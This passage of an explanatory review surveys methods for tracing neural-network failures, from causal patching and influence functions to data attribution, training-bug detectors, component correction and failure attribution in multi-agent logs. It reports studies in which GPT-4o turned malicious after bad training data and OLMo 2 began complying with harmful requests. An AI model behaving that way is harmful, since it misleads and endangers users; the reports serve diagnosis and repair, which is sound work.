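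This score separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. In a control that removed other sets of three heads and did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. Holding the backups at their original outputs while removing the three main heads eliminated another 0.57 of the margin, which confirmed that the backups were compensating.

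The evidence is weaker in 12 further tests, where the score agreed with measured compensation 11 times but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a suspected component to start from. It is most useful to an engineer who has strong reasons to blame a component but finds that removing it changes nothing.

### States the network never enters

An intervention can produce a combination of activations that no real input produces, and the network's response may then reveal little about its normal failures. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiny network that outputs class A if any of three units is active. Inputs of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, inputs of class B activate none, and no natural input activates unit 3.

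The researchers took the difference between the two classes' average activations in the layer below and added it to the activations of a class B input. The network changed its answer to A. But for one of the two class B inputs, the intervention activated only unit 3, a route that the network otherwise never uses, so the changed answer does not confirm that the network recognises class A by this difference.

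In tests on real models, three common methods, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, all moved the activations away from their natural range. The methods' conclusions may still be right, because the shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but an engineer may not know whether it does.

Zero ablation is especially likely to create unnatural activations, because zero may never occur naturally. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that other researchers object to using either zeros or averages, and instead use values from a real input. That helps, but Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates from two real inputs can still produce an unnatural combination. For example, if a detector's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but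 taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside.

Their own remedy, for methods that learn which direction to change, is a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to averages of natural ones with the intended properties. In an artificial test, this cut the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk but does not rule out a hidden route. Wang and colleagues used a cruder safeguard, limiting the strength of steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

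### Compared with what?

Patching explains a difference between two inputs, so the result depends on the comparison input. In the pedestrian example, the comparison image showed the same person in front of a wall, and patching identified the hedge unit H as the cause. Suppose the engineer had instead used an image of someone in a bright jacket beside the same hedge, with O at 3 and H still at 2. Patching H would then change nothing, while patching O would raise the score from −2 to 2. Both results are correct. The hedge explains why the detector missed this person but found the same person in front of a wall, and the faint outline explains why it missed this person but found the one in the bright jacket.

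Hase and colleagues saw a related effect. Tracing results were most clearly related to edit success when the edits used prompts with a noisy subject, as the tracing did. They ruled out the other differences between the tasks and attributed the relationship to the noisy input.

The best protection against mistaking an association for a cause is to compare many pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected property. Dupre la Tour and Mossing come close by comparing two answers to the same prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one and can patch in either direction. For cases without such a pair, it offers zero ablation, with a warning that zeros are unnatural by construction.

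### A cause of the output or the defect to repair?

Even a sound intervention may trace a failure to a part that is working as it should. Unit H causes the miss beside the hedge, but switching it off permanently could cause false alarms. For example, in an image of a hedge with nobody there, a gap between the leaves might give a faint outline, so that O is 0.3, C is 0 and H is 2. The score is 0.6 − 5 = −4.4, and the detector correctly reports nothing. Without H, the score would be 0.6, and the car would brake even though nobody was there.

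H therefore responds correctly to hedges and prevents false alarms. The defect may be that the penalty for hedges is too large, or that O responds too weakly to people who are partly hidden. Testing successful inputs as well as failed ones reveals this. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures ablation specificity, the effect of an ablation on its target divided by its effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the ablation does only general damage.

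In the malicious versions of GPT-4o, subtracting the "toxic persona" latent suppresses the behaviour, and so does restoring the latent associated with the assistant's usual replies. Wang and colleagues also took a model trained on insecure code and removed the behaviour by training it further on 200 harmless examples. But the researchers had caused the failure with bad training examples, and models trained on correct examples did not develop it. Changing a latent can therefore repair a model even when the latent was not the original defect.

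Dimakopoulos and colleagues show the same gap for factual errors. They fine-tuned three language models on sets of questions and answers in which 0 to 100 per cent of the facts were new to the model. Models trained on a larger share of new facts got more questions wrong afterwards. Steering a single latent restored some of the lost accuracy, and 72 to 87 per cent of the recovered answers were ones the same model could give after training only on facts it already knew. That knowledge was still in the weights, and the latent affected access to it. An engineer who controls the training set could leave out the new facts, while steering would help one who has only the finished model.

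## Does the fault lie in the training data or the training program?

Bad advice in the training data made GPT-4o malicious, and the researchers knew this because they had added the advice themselves. But engineers usually start with a failing network and no record of what caused the failure. If they can retrain it, they can correct either the training examples or the program that turned those examples into weights. Both kinds of defect affect the same weights, so engineers can rarely tell from the finished network alone which one caused the failure.

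### Estimating the effect of one training example

The direct way to test a training example is to delete it, retrain the network from scratch and see whether the failure disappears. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and it takes a full training run for every example. An influence function estimates the result without any retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as:

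I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the input whose output the engineer wants to explain. The loss gradients on these inputs, ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′), are lists with one number per weight. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. The formula multiplies by its inverse, H⁻¹, because removing an example shifts the weights further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

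Dividing I by the number of training examples n gives the estimated rise in the loss on z′ if z were removed. (Some papers, such as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), add a minus sign in this step because they define influence as the effect of giving an example more weight.) When z′ is a failure, the training examples with negative estimates are the suspects, since removing them should lower the loss.

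Suppose a detector has two weights and 1,000 training images, and the loss has a curvature of 2 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second. A missed pedestrian has the gradient (1, 1), training image A has (−2, 0) and training image B has (0, −1). Multiplying the pedestrian's gradient by each training image's gradient gives −2 for A and −1 for B, so A looks more harmful. Dividing by the curvature first gives −1 for A and −2 for B. Removing B should therefore help more, lowering the loss on the missed pedestrian by about 0.002.

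### Why the estimate can fail in deep networks

The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks seldom meet this condition. For example, if a unit replaces negative sums with zero, we can double its incoming weights and its constant, then halve its outgoing weights, without changing any of the network's outputs. The loss is flat in that direction, so the curvature is zero and H has no inverse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes this as a known property of neural networks.

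A common fix is to add a small constant to the curvature, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that such fixes shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. That effect is also an awkward target because it varies with the randomness of retraining and can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If a detector learned to ignore people beside hedges from 200 nearly identical images, deleting one would change almost nothing because the other 199 would remain.

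The Hessian is also hard to use for large networks, because with a billion weights, it has a billion times a billion entries. Programs therefore approximate it, or omit it and compare gradients directly. In the example above, comparing gradients directly would have identified the wrong image as the cause.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that had the property. They then took test sentences that only the first model handled correctly and counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. With the best version, 86 per cent of them did for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30 per cent did for "himself" and "herself", where an ordinary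 keyword search reached 100 per cent.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both things that a fact connects, such as Paris and France. Removing the supposed sources of a fact also often did not remove the fact from the model. The model trained on Wikipedia correctly produced about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. The researchers then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and those that mentioned either half if it was not too common. The retrained model lost 261 of these facts but still produced about 400 correctly. Some of those may have been guesses or inferences from related text. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

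*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the sources are known, because the team fine-tuned a language model on invented facts that appear nowhere else. A method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the sources when one document taught each fact, but less than 10 per cent when 50 differently worded documents did. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. This is a problem for debugging, since a fault in the data will often appear in many examples.

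Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains a factor of 1 − p, so a token that the model has learned to predict with 99 per cent confidence contributes almost nothing. The examples from which the model learned most thoroughly can therefore look the least influential. Using −log[p/(1 − p)] instead removes this factor. Making this change and scoring each document by only its few highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The change of loss also improved the results of retraining tests on an existing set of real facts by up to 4.9 times.

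### Grouping failures by the examples behind them

Slice discovery usually groups failures that have similar representations in some network. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead group failures that the same training examples influenced. In their view, this is what it means for two failures to have the same cause.

InfEmbed compresses the gradient of each training example and test input to a list of 100 numbers. The dot product of a training example's list and a test input's list approximates their influence score. With a million training images, using the influence scores themselves would take a million numbers per test input. InfEmbed then clusters the test inputs by their lists, using K-means.

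If the calculation uses only the last layer, two inputs tend to end up in the same group when this product is large:

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

Here x is the list of activations that enter the last layer, y is the true label (1 for the right class and 0 for the others) and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Suppose a detector misses two pedestrians, giving each a probability of 0.2 of being a pedestrian. Both have y − p = (0.8, −0.8), so the first part of the product is 1.28. For a miss and a false alarm made with equal confidence, it is −1.28, which tends to put them in different groups. For a miss and a correct detection made with 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.08. The grouping therefore accounts for both the type of error and the similarity of the activations, without a setting like Domino's γ to balance them.

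On the benchmark from Eyuboglu's group, InfEmbed was more precise than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and weakness. For rare subclasses in photographs, 65 per cent of InfEmbed's ten top-ranked images belonged to the true slice, against 40 per cent for Domino. On a second benchmark, InfEmbed found 91 per cent of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85 per cent for PlaneSpot, but 15 per cent of the weaknesses it reported were false, compared with 7 per cent for PlaneSpot.

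InfEmbed also lists the opponents of a slice, the training examples with the most negative total influence on it. For a classifier of everyday photographs, one slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The slice's strongest opponents were images from various classes that all showed a clock hand, which apparently resembles a thin snake. Grouping by appearance alone might not have put these failures in the same slice.

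Wang and colleagues treat the opponents as the root cause, which goes further than their evidence. In one experiment, they added a mark, such as a stripe, to every training X-ray of patients in mid-puberty and to no others. The trained network then failed on unmarked X-rays of such patients, and about 80 per cent of the opponents carried the mark. But because the mark and the age group coincided exactly in the training data, the list of opponents was not enough to tell them apart. A person still had to look at the images and notice the mark. Removing the marks and retraining would have been a more direct test.

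Sometimes the fault is in the label that defines the failure. InfEmbed found 139 test news articles on which a classifier was 3 per cent accurate. Most were labelled "science/technology", but the classifier had called them "business". They included stories about Intel's profits and Google's new desktop search. Either label is defensible for these stories, so correcting the training program would not help.

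### Removing the suspects and retraining

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so checking it means retraining the model. This takes a lot of computation even for research models. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies this test to a fault that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, a language model whose developers published its training data and several intermediate versions. One late training stage used 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Before this stage, the model refused requests such as one to write false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Afterwards it often complied, although it still refused if the user left out the word limit.

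The attribution method compares activations and needs no Hessian:

1. Take 150 harmful requests that the earlier version refuses and the later version answers. Feed both responses to the earlier version, average its activations over each response, and subtract the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of these differences is the probe.
2. For each training pair, subtract the average activations of the rejected answer from those of the accepted one.
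3. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference points in the same direction as the probe.

In the five pairs the probe ranked highest, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and repeated the training stage. Harmful answers to 120 separate prompts fell by 63 per cent, with no loss on tests of mathematics and instruction-following. Rankings by a gradient method or another language model led to smaller drops, though both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Ranking the data with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods.

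Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top pairs cut harmful answers by 78 per cent. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because swapping adds thousands of examples of refusing, which could reduce harmful answers whatever had caused them. The pairs came from 20 language models, and leaving out the four worst sources reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent. Those four sources may be the most useful ones for a team that commissions such data to address.

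A later test was much less encouraging. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that became more common, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10 per cent did not make the model say it less. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

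Poor attribution methods could explain this, so Rosser and Lee also tried them on a case with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model malicious in general when it is trained on them. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples among them | Malicious answers after retraining |
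|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC (influence function) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judgement by a language model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The probe and the language model clearly work when a distinct set of examples causes the failure. Although 71 per cent of the examples the influence function picked were bad, removing them was barely better than removing examples at random. Removing a set of mostly bad examples can therefore still leave most of the failure in place.

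The other behaviours probably did not come from any small set of examples. Most also appeared when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems. They suspect that the model had already acquired these behaviours at an earlier stage, and that almost any training on question-and-answer text brings them out. Part of the change was also that the model gave usable replies more often, 14.5 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 49 per cent afterwards. Because the fine-tuning was small in scale, it is unclear whether filtering would work better in a full training run.

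Refusal was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding them to the coding problems brought it back. This fits Goodfire's result, also about refusals, and suggests that data attribution works for some behaviours but not others. A team can check whether it works for a given behaviour by also removing random examples as a control.

### How a training program goes wrong

If the data are sound, the fault may be in the settings or code of the training program. Four common mistakes leave different signs:

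| Mistake | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Each step overshoots the best value | The loss swings or grows |
| Unsuitable activation function | Gradients shrink on their way back through the layers | The early layers hardly change |
| All weights in a layer start equal | Its units receive the same updates and stay identical | Visible in the code before training |
| Wrong loss function | Training improves something other than the task | The loss falls but accuracy does not rise |

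The learning rate can determine whether training lowers or raises the loss. For example, a network with a single weight w and the loss w²/2 has the gradient w. If w starts at 1, a learning rate of 0.5 moves it to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125, approaching the minimum at zero. A learning rate of 2.5 moves it to −1.5, 2.25 and then about −3.4, so every step increases the loss.

The activation function matters because its slope multiplies the gradient at every layer. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that was once standard, has a slope of at most 0.25. After ten layers, the slopes alone can shrink a gradient to about a millionth of its size.

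### From training traces to a diagnosis

Several tools look for such signs automatically. According to Humbatova and colleagues, DeepLocalize adds a small piece of code to the training program to record the loss, weights, gradients and activations during training. It compares these with a list of known symptoms and reports the type of problem, the layer where it appeared and when. DeepDiagnosis checks for more symptoms and suggests fixes for many of them. When it detects vanishing gradients, for example, it stops training and suggests adding or deleting a layer or replacing the sigmoid.

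UMLAUT combines this kind of monitoring with checks of the program itself. Its ten rules of thumb come from textbooks, courses, blogs and similar sources. They cover problems such as input data on the wrong scale, an unusual learning rate and a suspiciously high accuracy after only a few passes through the data.

Neuralint converts the training program into a graph of layers and settings and checks the graph against 23 rules, without training the network. One rule requires the starting weights in a layer to differ from one another, and another requires the loss function to suit the output of the last layer.

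DeepFD learns its rules from examples. Its developers took working programs, inserted up to five faults into each and recorded how training went. They reduced each recording to 160 numbers, such as the variance of a quantity over time, and trained three simple classifiers to detect the faults. For a new program, DeepFD trains the network 20 times and reports every fault that any of the classifiers detects. It can detect only five types: a wrong loss function, optimiser (the rule for updating weights), learning rate, activation function or number of passes through the data. It does not identify which layer is affected or whether a value is too high or too low.

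### The comparison on 22 faulty programs

Humbatova and colleagues ran DeepDiagnosis, UMLAUT, Neuralint and DeepFD on the same 22 programs. Thirteen were working programs for recognising digits, classifying small photographs or sorting news, into which a software tool had inserted a single fault. The other nine came from questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, and were the only ones from a collection of 58 that earlier researchers could reliably reproduce. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) added GPT-4, which was given the code and asked to list possible faults.

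Recall is the share of a program's real faults that a tool reports, and precision is the share of the reported faults that are real.

| Tool | Recall, known repair only | Precision, known repair only | Recall, equivalent repairs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

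The scores for UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis are somewhat generous because they exclude misleading advice that a programmer using the tools would have to deal with. UMLAUT advised using the softmax activation function in the last layer of 20 of the 22 programs, but in 73 per cent of those cases the layer already used it. DeepDiagnosis often made the same mistake.

DeepFD's lead is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 13 inserted faults, nine belong to the five types it can diagnose, and it named the right type for four of those nine. It usually lists about three of the five types, so picking the same number at random would include the right one in 5.4 of the nine cases on average. DeepFD did better than the other three tools on the real faults, but those faults came from the collection its developers had used to evaluate it.

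### Counting other repairs that work

The last column of the table comes from neutrality analysis, the method that Humbatova and colleagues use to find alternatives to the known repair. It searches outwards from each faulty program:

1. Change one setting at a time, for example by doubling the number of units in a layer or dividing the learning rate by ten.
2. Keep the variants that, on average over ten training runs, do at least as well as the version they came from, and continue from the best five.
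3. Record every variant that matches or beats the known repair, and stop after 48 hours.

The search found an average of 69 alternative repairs for the inserted faults and 28 for the real ones, but none for four of the programs. Each tool then received credit for its best match among all the repairs.

Accepting any of several repairs is fairer than insisting on one answer, but it also makes lucky guesses more likely to count. One of the digit programs has 240 alternative repairs, and a tool that names several settings will probably match one of them. Part of DeepFD's rise from 0.31 to 0.61 may therefore be luck. Scoring random lists of settings of the same length against the same repairs would show how much of the rise is due to luck.

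### Did GPT-4 have an advantage?

GPT-4 listed the correct type for every inserted fault in all ten repetitions. Its precision implies that it usually listed three or four of the 16 possible types, and a random list of that length would contain the correct one less than a quarter of the time. The length of its lists therefore does not fully explain why it performed best.

However, the inserted faults suit a language model, because each is a single odd setting in otherwise ordinary code and the prompt usually named the dataset and the task. Anyone who has read many programs for recognising handwritten digits can spot a strange learning rate without knowing how training went. On the real programs, which had up to five faults each, GPT-4's recall was 0.62 against the known repairs and 0.79 when alternative repairs also counted.

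GPT-4 may also have already seen some of the answers. The real faults come from public posts, and the programs with inserted faults were also available online. If GPT-4 had memorised the posts, it should have done best on the real faults, but it did worse on them, with recall of 0.10 and 0.20 for two of them. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but prior exposure may still have helped with some programs. One of the researchers also matched GPT-4's free-text answers to fault types by hand, and some of those matches may have been too generous.

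GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far better at programming, so these scores are a poor guide to what a team could expect today. Newer models may have learned from the benchmark's published faults and repairs, so a fair test needs new faults in unpublished code, preferably several per program.

The benchmark also does not test whether a tool can tell a bad program from bad data, which matters in practice. It excludes faults inserted into the training data because the tools were not designed to find them. High recall therefore shows only that a tool can choose among settings once somebody knows that the program is at fault.

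### Telling the two apart

Suppose the pedestrian team wants to know why its detector misses 11 per cent of small pedestrians. The numbers in this example, like the test set, are invented. Only 4,000 of the 40,000 pedestrians in the training set are small, so an obvious guess is that the detector was trained on too few small pedestrians.

The team first runs the detector on its training images, where it misses 10 per cent of the small pedestrians and 1 per cent of the large ones. Deep networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so the detector's failure to learn some of the small pedestrians is suspicious. If it had missed small pedestrians only in new images, the team would look first for missing variety in the training data, though training for too long can cause the same problem.

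Wrong labels could be the reason, so the team checks 100 of the missed training examples by hand and finds that 98 have correct labels. The team then looks at the training record. The total loss fell smoothly, so a monitoring tool would report no problem, but the loss on small pedestrians hardly fell. The code adds up the loss over every pixel, so a pedestrian who covers a twentieth of the area of another counts about a twentieth as much.

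This is a plausible explanation, but so far only an association. To test it, the team trains four versions, changing the data, the loss, both or neither. It trains each version five times and averages the miss rates on the small pedestrians in the test set:

| Training set | Loss added up over pixels | Each pedestrian counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Twice as many small pedestrians | 8.9% | 4.5% |

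The miss rate differs by about 0.6 points between repeated runs of the same version. Changing the loss function lowers it by 6.2 points on the original data, far more than chance would explain. Once the loss function is corrected, the extra data lower the miss rate by only another 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

With the old loss, however, the extra data lower the miss rate by 2.1 points, because doubling the number of small pedestrians also doubles their share of the loss. A team that tried only this repair would have seen a real improvement and blamed the training set. Comparing all four versions shows that the extra data were mostly compensating for the fault in the program. Before adopting the new loss, the team has to check how well the model detects large pedestrians, which now count for less during training.

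## Which part of a larger system caused the failure?

The detector may have found the pedestrian and another component then lost the information, in which case a better loss function would not help the pedestrian team. A car also has components that track people from frame to frame, estimate distances and decide when to brake, and several of these may be trained. To find out which component to repair, engineers can correct one component's output, let the rest of the system run and see whether the failure disappears. This test is often easier to do between components than inside a neural network, because people can usually read what components pass to each other.

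### Correcting one component at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this for a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three trained components, which run one after another:

1. The visual detector lists words that fit the photograph and gives each one a score. It knows 1,000 words.
2. The language model turns the words into sentences without seeing the photograph, and passes on the 500 most likely ones.
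3. The reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and chooses the caption.

Paid online workers corrected each component's output by adding or removing words, deleting sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, or picking the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The remaining components then ran on the corrected output, and workers rated the new caption. The table gives the results for 1,000 photographs.

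| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The paper also gives these gains as 18, 3, 27 and 50 per cent of the original 57.8. The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker.

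The experiment measures where a correction helps most, which may not be where the errors begin. The reranker has an advantage because it comes last, so someone who picks a good caption out of ten also discards the mistakes that the detector and the language model made in the other nine. However, for 19.2 per cent of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

A better language model could probably achieve more than the small gain measured, because workers could delete the model's sentences but not write new ones. For one photograph, the detector correctly listed "horse", but the language model gave the scene such a low probability that none of its sentences described it.

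### Why a correct input can make the output worse

Nushi and colleagues call components entangled when their errors are so mixed up that nobody can assign blame to just one of them. In one case, any of three components could have prevented a caption from mentioning a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

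Entanglement can also cause a correction to introduce a new error. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". When workers removed the word, the caption became worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's verbs left seven fewer photographs with satisfactory captions than correcting nothing, though this drop could be due to chance. Correcting only the nouns raised the share of photographs with satisfactory captions to 69.1 per cent, slightly more than correcting both.

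The risk is greater when engineers have tuned one component to make up for another's weaknesses. Suppose a detector reports low confidence when it sees children, so the team sets the car to brake at 30 per cent confidence. If a new detector reports higher confidence for every pedestrian-like shape, the car may brake for shadows at the old threshold, even if the new detector is more accurate by itself.

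### Two faults that matter only together

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses a partly hidden person in one frame out of five. A tracking program, which stores people's positions, deletes the position of anyone the detector misses for a single frame, so the car brakes too late.

| | Tracker deletes after one missed frame | Tracker waits for three missed frames |
|---|---|---|
| Detector skips one frame in five | Brakes too late | Brakes in time |
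| Detector finds the person in every frame | Brakes in time | Brakes in time |

Correcting either component prevents the failure, just as correcting either of two units in a network prevents an error that requires both. The choice between the repairs depends on their side effects. For example, a tracker that waits longer before dropping a person it no longer detects will keep the car braking for people who have already left the road.

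Other failures disappear only when engineers correct both components, for example if the detector omits a word that the language model would not have used anyway. Testing every combination is more practical here than inside a network, since three components have only 8 combinations and ten have 1,024.

In the captioning system, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting everything. The components may still depend on each other, because two opposite effects on the sum can cancel out. Photographs that any one of several corrections would fix make the sum too large, while photographs that need several corrections at once make it too small.

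### Explaining a single crash

An average over 1,000 photographs is little help in explaining why one particular car crashed. The usual test for the cause of a single event is the but-for test, under which A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. The test misses redundant causes, such as two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest when either match alone would have started the fire. Actual causality is a mathematical theory of the causes of particular past events that also covers such cases.

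Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, apply the theory to a simulated car. A neural network uses laser scans of the surroundings to steer the car along a track with round obstacles. They test the obstacles as possible causes, so the method needs no access to the network. They define an explanation as a set of obstacles that still leads to the same crash when all the others are removed, but no longer does if any obstacle in the set is removed too.

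"The same crash" means a collision with the same obstacle. In one scene, the car still crashed after an obstacle was removed, but it hit a different one, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash. An explanation also cannot include obstacles the car had not yet observed.

Testing every set of obstacles takes too long for complicated scenes, so the researchers first rank the obstacles by responsibility:

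responsibility of an obstacle = 1 / (size of the smallest set that contains it and whose removal changes the crash)

The set must contain no unnecessary members. Suppose the car swerves around obstacle A and hits obstacle B. Removing either obstacle prevents the crash, so each has a responsibility of 1. If another obstacle, C, beside A would have forced the same swerve, preventing the swerve requires removing both A and C, so each of those has a responsibility of ½.

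The program estimates each obstacle's responsibility by removing obstacles at random, adds obstacles in rank order until the crash recurs, and then drops any unnecessary ones. On 32 simulated crashes, the typical explanation contained two or three obstacles. For scenes with 15 obstacles, this guided search took a median of 399 simulator runs with 200 random removals, compared with 1,152 for an exhaustive search. For scenes with six obstacles, the guided search was slower, at 237 runs compared with 64, because the random removals alone took 200.

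### When a small change would have been enough

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and it often makes many obstacles look equally important. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore move obstacles instead and take the distance into account:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome, again without unnecessary moves. The only explanation for one of the crashes consists of obstacles 7, 8 and 9.

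| Obstacle | Responsibility by removal | Distance-weighted responsibility | Part of the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | Yes |

A score of 0.90 means a change of about 0.11 was enough to avoid the crash, while 0.36 corresponds to a change of about 1.8. Distance weighting ranks the explanation's three obstacles first, whereas removal does not distinguish among the five.

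The example also shows that two reasonable definitions of a cause can give different answers. Removing obstacle 0 prevents the crash, so it is a but-for cause. But the car also crashes when only obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are present, so obstacle 0 is not needed to reproduce the crash. Presumably the car takes another path when only obstacle 0 is missing, but returns to a bad one when most of the obstacles are gone. An engineer who wants a simple test case needs the explanation, while one who wants to know what would have prevented this crash needs the but-for causes. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that but-for explanations may suit failures better, and leave them for future work.

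Yaacov and colleagues tested their method on 15 tracks in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes per track type. The method generally needed fewer simulator runs than the version based on removal. They also measured how early each ranking covered all the obstacles in every possible explanation of a crash. Distance-weighting did better in 74 of 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and tied in the remaining one.

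Both papers measure how efficiently a program finds explanations, but not whether they help anyone repair the car. The obstacles are triggering conditions in Burton's sense. Engineers can use them to choose which scenes to reproduce or train on, but not to tell whether the laser scanner or the steering network is at fault. The method also assumes that the same scene always leads to the same drive, which is true in these simulators but not on a road.

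### Two definitions of the failing step

Replaying a failure is even harder when the components are language-model agents. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task and send each other messages, which the system records in a log. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a wrong result.

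Researchers define the responsible step in two main ways. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest decisive error:

failing step = the first step t whose correction turns the failed run into a success

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return:

failing step = the first step t after which every possible continuation fails

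The definitions give different answers when one agent has the task of catching another's mistakes. Here is an invented log:

1. A planning agent asks when a museum opened.
2. A search agent finds a web page that gives 1958, but reports 1985.
3. A calculating agent works out the museum's age from 1985.
4. A checking agent, which should compare the facts with the web page, approves the result.
5. The planning agent gives the user the wrong age.

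Correcting step 2 would have prevented the failure, so step 2 is the earliest decisive error. But the system could still have recovered until the checking agent failed to catch the error at step 4, so step 4 is the cause under the second definition. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a verifier overlooks an invented fact.

Taken literally, both definitions can fail when a log contains two mistakes. Zhang and colleagues allow the actions after the corrected step to be corrected too. In a log with two unrelated mistakes, the first therefore counts as decisive even if correcting it alone would not have prevented the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue after the correction without further corrections. Under that definition, a log with two fatal mistakes may have no decisive step.

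Defining the failing step as the point of no return would push it towards the end of the log, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a later agent could almost always recover by luck. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering each agent's role. They count a mistake as recoverable only while an agent whose task is to correct it has yet to act.

*CoLFA* (2026) describes the separate rule for instructions between agents in LongRCA, another collection of failed runs. The step that gave the instruction is responsible if the instruction already contains the decisive error, and the recipient's step is responsible if the recipient departs from a sound instruction.

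### Can a language model find the failing step?

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs in a benchmark called Who&When. Most come from teams of agents that a program had assembled for a particular task, and the rest from Magentic-One, a system that people designed by hand. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each log. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find them in three ways:

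- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

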